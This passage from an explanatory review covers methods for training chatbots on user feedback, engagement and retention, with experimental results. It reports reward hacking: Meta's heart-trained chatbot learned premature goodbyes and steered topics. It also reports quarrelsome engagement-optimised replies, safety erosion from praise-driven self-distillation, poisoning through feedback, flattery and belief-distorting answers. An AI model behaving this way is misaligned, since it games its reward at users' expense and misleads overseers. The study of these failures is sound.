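Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the model should have stopped. The last two words, "is wet", get almost none because they are the obvious continuation of "YES, water". A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the "YES".

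The same idea can be written as a loss, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDPO}}(\theta) = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, o, y_{<i})\big)$$

The bar means that each update holds the teacher fixed and moves the student towards it. Suppose that after "YES" the student gives the comma a probability of 70 per cent, ending the answer 25 per cent and everything else 5 per cent, while the teacher gives them 7, 90 and 3 per cent. This position adds 1.32 to the loss. The loss covers every token the model could have written, whereas the advantages cover only the tokens it did write. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two versions give the same update on average, and use the advantages because they are simpler.

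SDPO needs no classifier to find the feedback, a step that produced many errors in the pipelines for logged chats. The researchers computed advantages for 24 example conversations. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative advantages. When the user's next message was "What is 27*4?", the values were close to zero throughout, so an unrelated message changes the model very little.

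However, a related message isn't always a complaint. A user who liked the casual email may ask for a formal version to send to someone else, and SDPO would still penalise "Hey". SDPO also can't determine whether a complaint, such as the hiker's about the packing list, applies to only one user.

### The link to the user's hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues also connect SDPO to the usual aim of alignment, which is to maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ that measures how much the user values an answer and that nobody can observe directly. They assume that each possible follow-up has a reward $r(x,y,o)$ for the user, and that users pick their next message with a probability proportional to $p(o \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}$, where $p(o \mid x)$ says how common the message is in general. They also assume that the model rescores its answer by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new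 evidence. It follows that

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, o)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)} = r(x,y,o) - \log Z(x,y)$$

where $Z(x,y)$ is the factor that makes the user's probabilities sum to 1. If $r(x,y)$ is the average of $r(x,y,o)$ over the messages the user might send, the average advantage of the whole answer is $r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y)$. In this sense SDPO implicitly maximises the hidden reward.

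The researchers call the assumptions idealised, and the one about Bayes' rule fails in their own example. Suppose the model writes a long answer 70 per cent of the time and a single word 30 per cent of the time, and that users complain about extra words after 30 per cent of long answers and 1 per cent of one-word answers. Under Bayes' rule, a complaint should raise the probability that the answer was long from 70 to 99 per cent. SDPO works because the model lowers that probability instead. The prompt presents the complaint as guidance, so the model treats it as an instruction rather than as evidence about what it wrote.

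$Z$ is also a problem because it depends on the answer. If one answer makes every possible follow-up five points less rewarding than another answer would, $r$ and $\log Z$ are both five lower, so the advantage is the same even though the user is worse off. The result is therefore better read as an intuition about the method than as a guarantee.

A better-informed teacher doesn't guarantee progress either. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that a loss of the kind SDPO uses can lower the student's expected reward even when the teacher's is higher. For example, suppose there are three possible answers, worth 1, 0.2 and 0. The student gives them 1, 49 and 50 per cent of the time, and the teacher 30, 10 and 60 per cent. The teacher averages 0.32 and the student 0.11, because the teacher often gives the best answer and the student almost never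 does. But the loss gives most weight to the answers the student already writes often, so training at first shifts the student from the answer worth 0.2 to the one worth 0.

An earlier method starts from the other side of the equation. SDPO asks how probable the answer is given the message, while *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) asks how probable the message is given the answer. Its messages don't come from users. The researchers wrote ten pieces of praise and ten complaints for each of three qualities: understanding, engagingness and following instructions. Examples are "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!" For each quality, with $F^+$ the praise and $F^-$ the complaints, a language model scores an answer by

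$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+} \log p(f \mid x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-} \log p(f \mid x,y)$$

and the final score is the average over the three. If the praise has an average log-probability of −12 after one answer and the complaints −15, the score is 3. The minus sign, which the researchers put in by hand, settles whether a message counts for or against the answer. Both halves are necessary. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the scorer, the method picked the preferred answer 66.4 per cent of the time across eight benchmarks, but 57.5 per cent without the praise and 54.7 per cent without the complaints.

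The researchers then had Llama write several answers to each of 100,000 prompts and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO. This raised Llama's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 28.7 to 33.2 per cent. The same scorer slightly lowered the result for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. ArmoRM, a reward model trained on about a million comparisons by people and GPT-4, brought Llama to 41.4 per cent in a similar pipeline. A model's general idea of how people react can replace some of the annotation, but in this test it improved Llama much less than a reward model trained on comparisons did.

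### Results on WildChat

SDPO does use real follow-ups. For the main experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues used the conversations in WildFeedback, the subset of WildChat that Shi and colleagues had filtered for signs of feedback, but not the rewritten answers that come with it. Leaving out conversations without a follow-up left about 14,000, with some 50,000 answers and replies. The data were off-policy because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, but unlike in RLHI, each complaint was about the answer it was paired with.

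The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval checks by program whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and conversations | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, coding and mathematics | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, filtered | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
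| Qwen3-8B, filtered | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT, filtered | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, filtered | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the changes are improvements, but all are small except Qwen3-4B's 8.2-point gain on AlpacaEval. Qwen3-8B's gain on IFEval amounts to about six of 541 prompts. The researchers give no margins of error for these scores, and some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Training on random conversations worked less well than training on filtered ones but did little harm.

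When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9 and only creative writing improved, so imitation doesn't explain SDPO's gains. SDPO used the same answers but raised the score, because it can also make a logged answer less probable.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, where they used SDPO to train models on 15,000 examples of real feedback from the WildReward project, which also come from WildChat. Qwen3-8B's scores fell from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval, from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval and from 62.3 to 60.5 on MMLU-Pro. Mistral's Ministral3-14B also scored lower on all three. Li and colleagues kept the original learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, but they trained an adapter and used a different selection of conversations. They were also testing SDPO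 as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. Still, the declines are larger than most of the gains in the original study, so the benefit seems to depend on details that neither team has isolated.

### Adapting to simulated users

The personalisation results look much stronger, but no real users took part. In the first test, Qwen3-4B summarised Reddit posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Qwen3-8B wrote the user's replies and also judged the results. After 50 interactions, the trained model won more than 85 per cent of comparisons with its original version, and after 200 it won more than 95 per cent. Training worked as well as putting the user's preferences in the prompt, and sometimes better. When the researchers reversed the preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adopted the opposite style.

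In the second test, Qwen3-8B learned first to avoid emojis, then to avoid filler praise, and then to answer directly with little formatting, with 500 interactions for each preference. It kept the earlier preferences while learning the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, served as both the simulated user and the judge because the smaller Qwen models had become too unreliable in those roles.

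The judge was told to ignore factual accuracy, so the win rates don't show whether the summaries stayed correct. The simulated users also gave unusually good feedback, because they were told to comment briefly on every answer, and only on how well it matched their profile. Li and colleagues compared simulated and real feedback by having a language model check whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and how to fix it. In a benchmark with simulated users, 97.0 per cent passed, compared with 50.4 per cent in the logs of real users. Matching the two sets for type of task narrowed the gap only slightly. A model learning from a real person would probably need many more than 50 interactions to adapt.

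### The comparison with Olmo 3's preference pairs

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the checkpoints between training stages of Olmo 3, its family of open models, which allows a rough comparison between SDPO and DPO. Starting from the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, SDPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.9 points, to 35.2. Olmo 3's own next stage, DPO on preference pairs, produced a checkpoint that scores 50.4 on the same test, 16.1 points above the starting checkpoint. The developers' paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), reports lower scores but a similar gap, from 21.8 before DPO to 43.3 after it.

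The gap is weak evidence about annotators, because they did not make these preference pairs. For many pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about a fiftieth the size, and the developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better. For others, GPT-4.1 rated answers from several models, and the developers used the lowest-rated answer as the rejected one. A third group covered longer conversations, in which language models also wrote the user's messages. People were involved mainly in writing some of the prompts and in the developers' informal "vibe tests" of candidate models.

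The developers found that the contrast between the two answers in a pair mattered a great deal. When they updated an older recipe with stronger models, both answers were good and the resulting model did no better than before. Deliberately including bad answers raised its average across nine tests from 55.4 to 57.4, and combining both kinds of pairs raised it to 60.4. A user's follow-up usually provides far less contrast, since the user may object to only a few words in an otherwise fine answer.

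The DPO stage also used far more data than SDPO, with 259,922 prompts against 14,000 conversations. It could learn from larger models, while SDPO's teacher was the student itself with one more message in its prompt. The Olmo team tuned the amount and mix of data to its own models, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues chose SDPO's learning rate on Qwen3-4B and kept it for Olmo. The fine-tuned checkpoint had already trained on 302,406 WildChat prompts, with answers from GPT-4.1 in place of older ones, so it may have had less left to learn from WildChat's users.

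Li and colleagues come closer to a fair test, because they gave each method the same 15,000 examples. To make DPO pairs, they had the model rewrite each logged answer in line with the feedback. Both methods lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score, from 44.5 to 43.8 with DPO and to 41.8 with SDPO. But the Olmo results suggest that user messages can further improve a model after preference training, since SDPO also raised the DPO checkpoint's score from 50.4 to 51.8.

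### Choosing what to learn from a message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) filters the signal before distillation to improve it. A judge model reads each reply to an AI agent and votes on whether the agent's last step was good, bad or neither. If the reply also contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a short hint, and only the hint goes into the teacher's prompt. A "thanks, looks good" affects the score but produces no hint. The judge brings back the reward model that SDPO had removed. The personalisation tests again used simulated users, whose preferences the system learned in about ten sessions.

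Li and colleagues' own method, SLIFT, sorts feedback by how widely it should apply. The model splits a message into separate points and compares each with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every valid answer to the request had to satisfy it, a "Spec" if it is a compatible extra that a valid answer could leave out, and "Null" if it gives no reliable direction. The complaint about YES or NO is a Fix. Asking for a kitchen analogy in an explanation is a Spec, and asking for an unrelated poem is Null. When Qwen3-8B sorted the real feedback, only 19.4 per cent of the points were Fixes, which should change how a model answers everyone, while 42.9 per cent were Specs and 37.7 per cent were Null.

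SLIFT trains one adapter on the Fixes alone, using a version of SDPO with an extra penalty for drifting from the original model. A second adapter learns from the Specs. It reads each new request and draft answer, and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a small change. Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose from 44.5 to 47.7 and its IFEval score from 82.6 to 86.4, with MMLU-Pro almost unchanged. Most of the AlpacaEval gain came from the Fixes, which alone raised the score to 47.0. When the researchers trained the first adapter on Fixes and Specs together, the score was only 44.6, because teaching one user's extra wishes as general rules cancelled nearly all the benefit. The sorting isn't perfect, since a separate judge model agreed with about 84 per cent of the labels on real feedback.

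The form of the feedback matters as well as its scope. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with feedback from a larger critic model instead of users. The teacher saw either a complete reference solution or a critique that copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones. After training, the model answered an average of 35.8 per cent of test problems correctly with the critique, 30.6 per cent with the reference solution, and 19.7 per cent with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only whether the final answer is right. The exact margins are uncertain because the test had 30 problems and the researchers report each method's best checkpoint on those same problems.

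The advantages for individual tokens help explain the difference. A reference solution differs in wording and approach, so the teacher gave lower probabilities to nearly every token the student had written, even when the student's solution was correct. With the critique, the probabilities fell mainly around the error. Stating that a step was correct without repeating it also produced slightly negative advantages across that step. Users rarely quote an answer back with one line changed. If the finding carries over to conversation, a user who pastes in a whole preferred version may give a less precise signal than one who points to the faulty sentence.

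### Hostile users and harmful praise

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". It ignores irrelevant messages, but a user's request to break rules is relevant, so the model can still learn from it. Attackers who poison a model through votes can only approve or reject what it writes, whereas under SDPO they can specify what it should have written. The researchers suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how the model interprets each follow-up, but they did not test this.

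Friendly feedback can also make a model less safe. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used a similar set-up with Qwen3-14B and 20 harmful requests that the model initially refused or answered safely. Another language model played a user who accepted and praised refusals, for example by thanking the model for its clear and firm response. After each update, the new model became the teacher for the next. On SORRY-Bench, a separate set of 440 unsafe questions, the share that the model answered rose from 31 per cent to as much as 55 per cent when it trained on its own answers, and to 64 per cent when it trained on answers written with the user's message in view.

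These figures are for the worst checkpoints, because the researchers selected for harmful behaviour, and training on 20 harmful requests is far from normal use. But replacing the simulated user with the single word "Excellent", which doesn't request any change, raised the share to 97 per cent in the version that trains on the teacher's answers. The cue "Do not help with my request" did not have this effect. Kleine Buening and colleagues' benchmarks did not test refusals, so the researchers would not have noticed a similar decline in their own models.

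Harmless requests chosen at random did not cause the problem on their own, but mixing them with the harmful ones did not prevent it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found some harmless requests that did cause it, by searching for those whose updates pushed the model towards unsafe answers. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the problem was worse in the larger ones.

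## Emoji reactions and engagement as rewards

A company with a large chat product can collect emoji reactions in bulk, train a model on them and test the result on its own users. Han, Chen and colleagues did this with Meta AI, Meta's general-purpose chatbot, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Their method, RLUF, trains the chatbot to write messages that users are likely to mark with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction.

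### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to react with a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful enough for training, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. They compared new users' reactions on the first day with whether those users were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for how many prompts and image requests they had made at the start. When a user's share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds.

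These differences are modest. If 40 per cent of new users normally stay, 8 per cent higher odds means about 42 per cent. Ten percentage points is also a very large increase for a reaction that only about one message in a thousand receives. People who give many hearts may be enthusiasts who would have come back whatever the chatbot answered, so a chatbot that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

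### Three rewards at three weights

The researchers built a reward model that takes up to ten turns of conversation and the chatbot's latest message, and estimates the probability that the message will get a heart. They trained it on a million examples. In a random sample of that size, only about 1,000 would have had a heart, and the model could have been right 99.9 per cent of the time by always predicting no heart. They therefore raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 per cent, or 100,000. This makes the model's scores much higher than the real rate of hearts, but they can still rank answers. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scores the first higher about 85 per cent of the time.

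Users put a heart on a single message, whereas annotators compare two answers. Han and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by taking an Anthropic dataset of annotators' comparisons, keeping only one answer from each pair, and labelling it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs, and the gap almost closed with more than 100,000 examples. However, the annotators had seen both answers when they chose, so the experiment measures the accuracy lost by removing the pairs, but not the effect of noise from users who react when they feel like it.

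Hearts were one of three rewards. The other two, for helpfulness and safety, came from reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The policy, an instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, generated four answers to each prompt and was trained on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts.

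| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
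| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

### What the live test measured

Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the moderate version and by 28 per cent with the aggressive one, from 1,000 to 1,280 per million prompts. If the earlier link between hearts and retention were causal, the larger increase would raise a user's odds of staying by about 0.02 per cent.

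The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million for the moderate version and from 187 to 374 for the aggressive one. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent when calculating these intervals, but one user can give many hearts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The moderate version's gain was only just significant and may be due to chance.

The researchers report that the average helpfulness score fell by 4 per cent with the moderate version and 16 per cent with the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Against the moderate version, they would prefer the baseline's answer 52 per cent of the time. The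 loss on a typical answer is therefore small, but it affects far more answers than the few hundred that gained a heart.

The most visible change was in tone. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, which were also where many of the hearts in the training data came from.

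A chatbot can also collect more hearts by changing what people talk about. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its average by drawing users towards prompts where it already scores well. Suppose factual questions earn one heart per thousand answers and companionship earns four. If companionship grows from 20 to 30 per cent of the traffic, the overall rate rises 19 per cent, from 1.6 to 1.9 per thousand, although no answer has improved. Assigning users at random doesn't prevent this, because each group still writes its own prompts.

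### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, when they have got what they came for. The chatbot's last message is often a farewell, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. These users were happy with the conversation rather than the farewell, but the reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts. The policy then learned to write farewells whether or not the conversation had gone well.

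The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent in the baseline to 2.8 per cent in the aggressive version. Both trained versions ended their messages with a follow-up question about half as often as before. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn to someone typing gibberish.

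Per million answers, the aggressive version produced about 20,800 more goodbyes and 280 more hearts. If the extra goodbyes received hearts at twice the normal rate, they would account for only about 21 of the 280, so most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The lack of clarifying questions may have hurt users more than the goodbyes did, because a chatbot that doesn't ask what someone meant has to guess.

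Han and colleagues limited the hack by lowering the weight on hearts. For future work, they suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is also high. With a simple weighted mix, more hearts can make up for a less helpful answer. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this while still allowing a goodbye to someone who is leaving.

The heart model gave low scores to proper refusals, as the *WildReward* model did before its developers corrected the labels. Han and colleagues tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this made little difference. They kept the data and relied on the safety reward to compensate, but the safety violations in the table show that it didn't fully do so.

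The heart model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, even though users do give hearts to factual answers they believe are correct. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. Hearts could therefore supplement the annotators' comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward, but not replace them.

### A good forecast and a poor target

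The heart model was much better at forecasting. Han and colleagues used it to score answers from ten earlier candidate models to the same 10,000 prompts, then averaged the scores for each model. None of the ten had been trained directly to earn hearts. The averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in live tests. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is strong. Before any user sees a new model, Meta can use such a score to check whether it is likely to earn fewer hearts and, if so, reject it.

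The score still predicted hearts fairly well after Meta trained on it. The average score rose by 18 per cent for the moderate version and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, and actual hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 per cent. But hearts had become a worse measure of quality. Across the ten earlier models, the rate of hearts had changed as a side effect of other work, so a higher rate could well mean a better chatbot. Once Meta trained for hearts directly, the policy could raise the rate by being cheerful and saying goodbye. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

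They also found that some signals, especially long-term ones such as retention, are much harder to predict, because whether a user returns next week rarely depends on one message. Developers of companion chatbots have still tried to optimise for retention.

### Chai and the difference between staying and returning

Chai is an app where people chat with characters who play friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on the app's conversation logs, without annotators. One kind of label counted a chatbot message as good if the user kept writing afterwards, and another if the user did not press the "retry" button to get a different reply. The chatbot was a six-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, and its parameters stayed the same. It wrote four replies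 to each user message, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest.

The researchers compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one, over 30 days and with new users in each group.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
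| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real, while the gap between the last two may not be. People seem to come back to a chatbot that rarely gives them a bad reply, even if each visit is no longer than before. An experiment with star ratings also suggests that avoiding bad replies helps. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9 to 10 per cent, while one that predicted the full four stars made almost no difference.

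*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes a similar pattern in Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The 10 per cent of users with the longest conversations had fewer conversations than average, although this is only a correlation. Engagement also depends on things other than the chatbot's words. When Irvine and colleagues added a one-second delay to Chai's replies, conversations became 3 per cent shorter.

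Rewarding a chatbot for getting users to reply can make it more controversial and less friendly. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained classifiers on the public logs of BlenderBot 3 and used them to choose among 20 candidate replies. When they chose the reply most likely to get any answer at all, the share of controversial replies rose from 17 to 24.5 per cent and that of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent. Crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the original bot's. When the researchers instead chose replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5 per cent and unfriendly ones to 6 per cent, and crowdworkers preferred these replies to the original bot's.

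Training Meta AI to earn heart reactions made it end conversations too early. Selecting for user replies made BlenderBot more quarrelsome. Selecting for users' joy had better results, but Pang and colleagues warn that it may also steer a chatbot away from serious subjects, such as injustice or a bad day.

### CharacterFlywheel

Meta made engagement the main goal for the AI characters that people can create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. Meta developed seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed another eight by April 2025. It tested each of those eight against the version then in use, normally with 10 per cent of traffic in each group for seven days.

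The researchers measured engagement in two ways:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in the group, $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of the week's periods in which user $i$ engaged, $S_i$ is that user's total engagement, and $A_i$ is 1 if the total is above zero. Nie and colleagues don't disclose the unit of $S_i$, which could be messages or minutes.

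Depth can be misleading on its own because it leaves out everyone who didn't engage. Suppose four of ten users send 50 messages each, so depth is 50. If a new model also attracts two casual users who send 10 messages each, depth falls to about 37, although nobody is chatting less.

Seven of the eight deployed versions raised both measures. The largest gains for a single version were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth, though picking the best of eight noisy results tends to exaggerate the gain. Some of the improvement came from changes other than training on feedback. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7 per cent, and the next version, which could send images unprompted and included other improvements, added another 2.1 per cent.

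To make its chatbot more engaging, Meta trained its main reward model on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply in each pair. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five user signals: whether the user would write again within ten minutes, send a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or leave written feedback. They used only the models for writing again and for thumbs-up, and only to help rank candidate replies for the chatbot to imitate. They judged these models unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

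Their reasons match much of what happened with RLUF. Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the reward model learns to favour long answers over questions. They also tend to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this bias to the flattery in the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, so a reward model can predict reactions from the activity without assessing the answer. It can also use the user's mood in earlier messages, which the latest reply did not cause.

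Annotators' preferences did not prevent over-optimisation either. On prompts from live traffic, the reward model scored the twelfth version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 65 per cent for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. This version also used far too many emojis. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60 per cent and treats anything above 65 as a warning. That limit is based on one clear failure and a handful of successes, but the three versions that followed it restored the upward trend.

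Meta also tracks superficial features of replies, such as length, lists and emojis, throughout training. In one experiment, emojis were hidden from the reward model, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The researchers now clean up the conversations they use as prompts. Other filters remove unsafe material and personal identifiers before annotation and training, and limit any one character to 3 per cent of the conversations.

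The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in later interactive chats only 50 to 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Meta therefore had to keep collecting new comparisons. It also needed fresh user traffic, because training on prompts from conversations with the latest version, rather than older ones, raised depth by 10.6 per cent and breadth by 1.6 per cent.

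The characters became better at staying in role, with violations of their instructions falling from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent between the second and eighth versions. However, the model's general ability declined. By launch, it scored 50.5 per cent on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 68.0 for the Llama model it came from, and it had lost almost 20 points on a programming test. Nie and colleagues list many other measures, including tone, refusals and formatting, but they don't include any measure of whether users felt less lonely or had become dependent on their characters.

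### Whether returning users are better off

OpenAI argues in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that people come back daily, weekly or monthly because ChatGPT is useful to them. It treats time spent differently, since a user who leaves quickly may have got what they needed. A flattering goodbye is less likely to bring people back than to get them to tap a heart, because returning takes more effort and they decide to do it after the pleasant moment has passed. Chai's results also support separating the two measures. But people can also return out of habit or loneliness.

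The argument is more delicate for a mental-health chatbot. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, optimised one called Ash for next-day retention. They kept the model's parameters fixed and had AI agents rewrite its system prompt, the instructions it reads before every conversation. In each of eight rounds, the agents studied recent conversations and proposed up to three new prompts. Clinicians reviewed these, and the company tested them on users for about 48 hours. It excluded any prompt that did worse on checks for safety and sycophancy, and adopted the best of the rest if it beat the current one.

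Multiplying the winners' measured gains gives a 29.4 per cent increase in retention. This is too high because a prompt that wins a noisy test usually owes part of its measured gain to chance. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate 13.2 per cent. Only two of the eight rounds gave a clear result on their own.

Zhu and colleagues defend their use of retention on practical grounds. Depression questionnaires are a burden to users, many people don't complete them, and symptoms change too slowly to guide a two-day test. Users also have to come back before a chatbot can help them in the longer term. In a separate study of Ash, depression scores improved more among people who used it more. That association would also appear if people who were getting better found it easier to keep using it. The researchers acknowledge that retention is only a proxy for the outcomes they care about.

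A randomised trial gives more reason for caution. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, the technique behind UPSHIFT, to make the chatbot seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

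Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to the colder versions. Across all versions, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, one more person shows this pattern.

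A retention metric would count the growing wish to return as a success. Short tests, such as the week for Meta's characters or the two days for Ash, make this worse because they measure a warm chatbot's appeal while it is still fresh. But Kirk and colleagues found no general harm from the relationship-seeking versions, and 45 per cent of participants came to both like and want the chatbot more. The sign of dependence is a trend in two ratings, not a diagnosis. The participants were also following a study schedule, so the trial doesn't show how often they would have come back by choice.

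Users' ratings can also miss potential harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort users' beliefs or make personal decisions for them, for example by confirming that someone was being persecuted or by writing every message to a romantic partner. The most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of either problem had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

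The share of thumbs-up fell well below average in conversations showing that the user had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted and then felt it didn't sound like them. But where users had come to believe something false, ratings stayed above average, presumably because most hadn't noticed.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Its choices included about as many disempowering answers as a random selection. Unlike the raters, who seemed to prefer such answers, the preference model did not favour them, but it did not reliably steer Claude away from them either.

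## The ChatGPT update that was withdrawn for flattery

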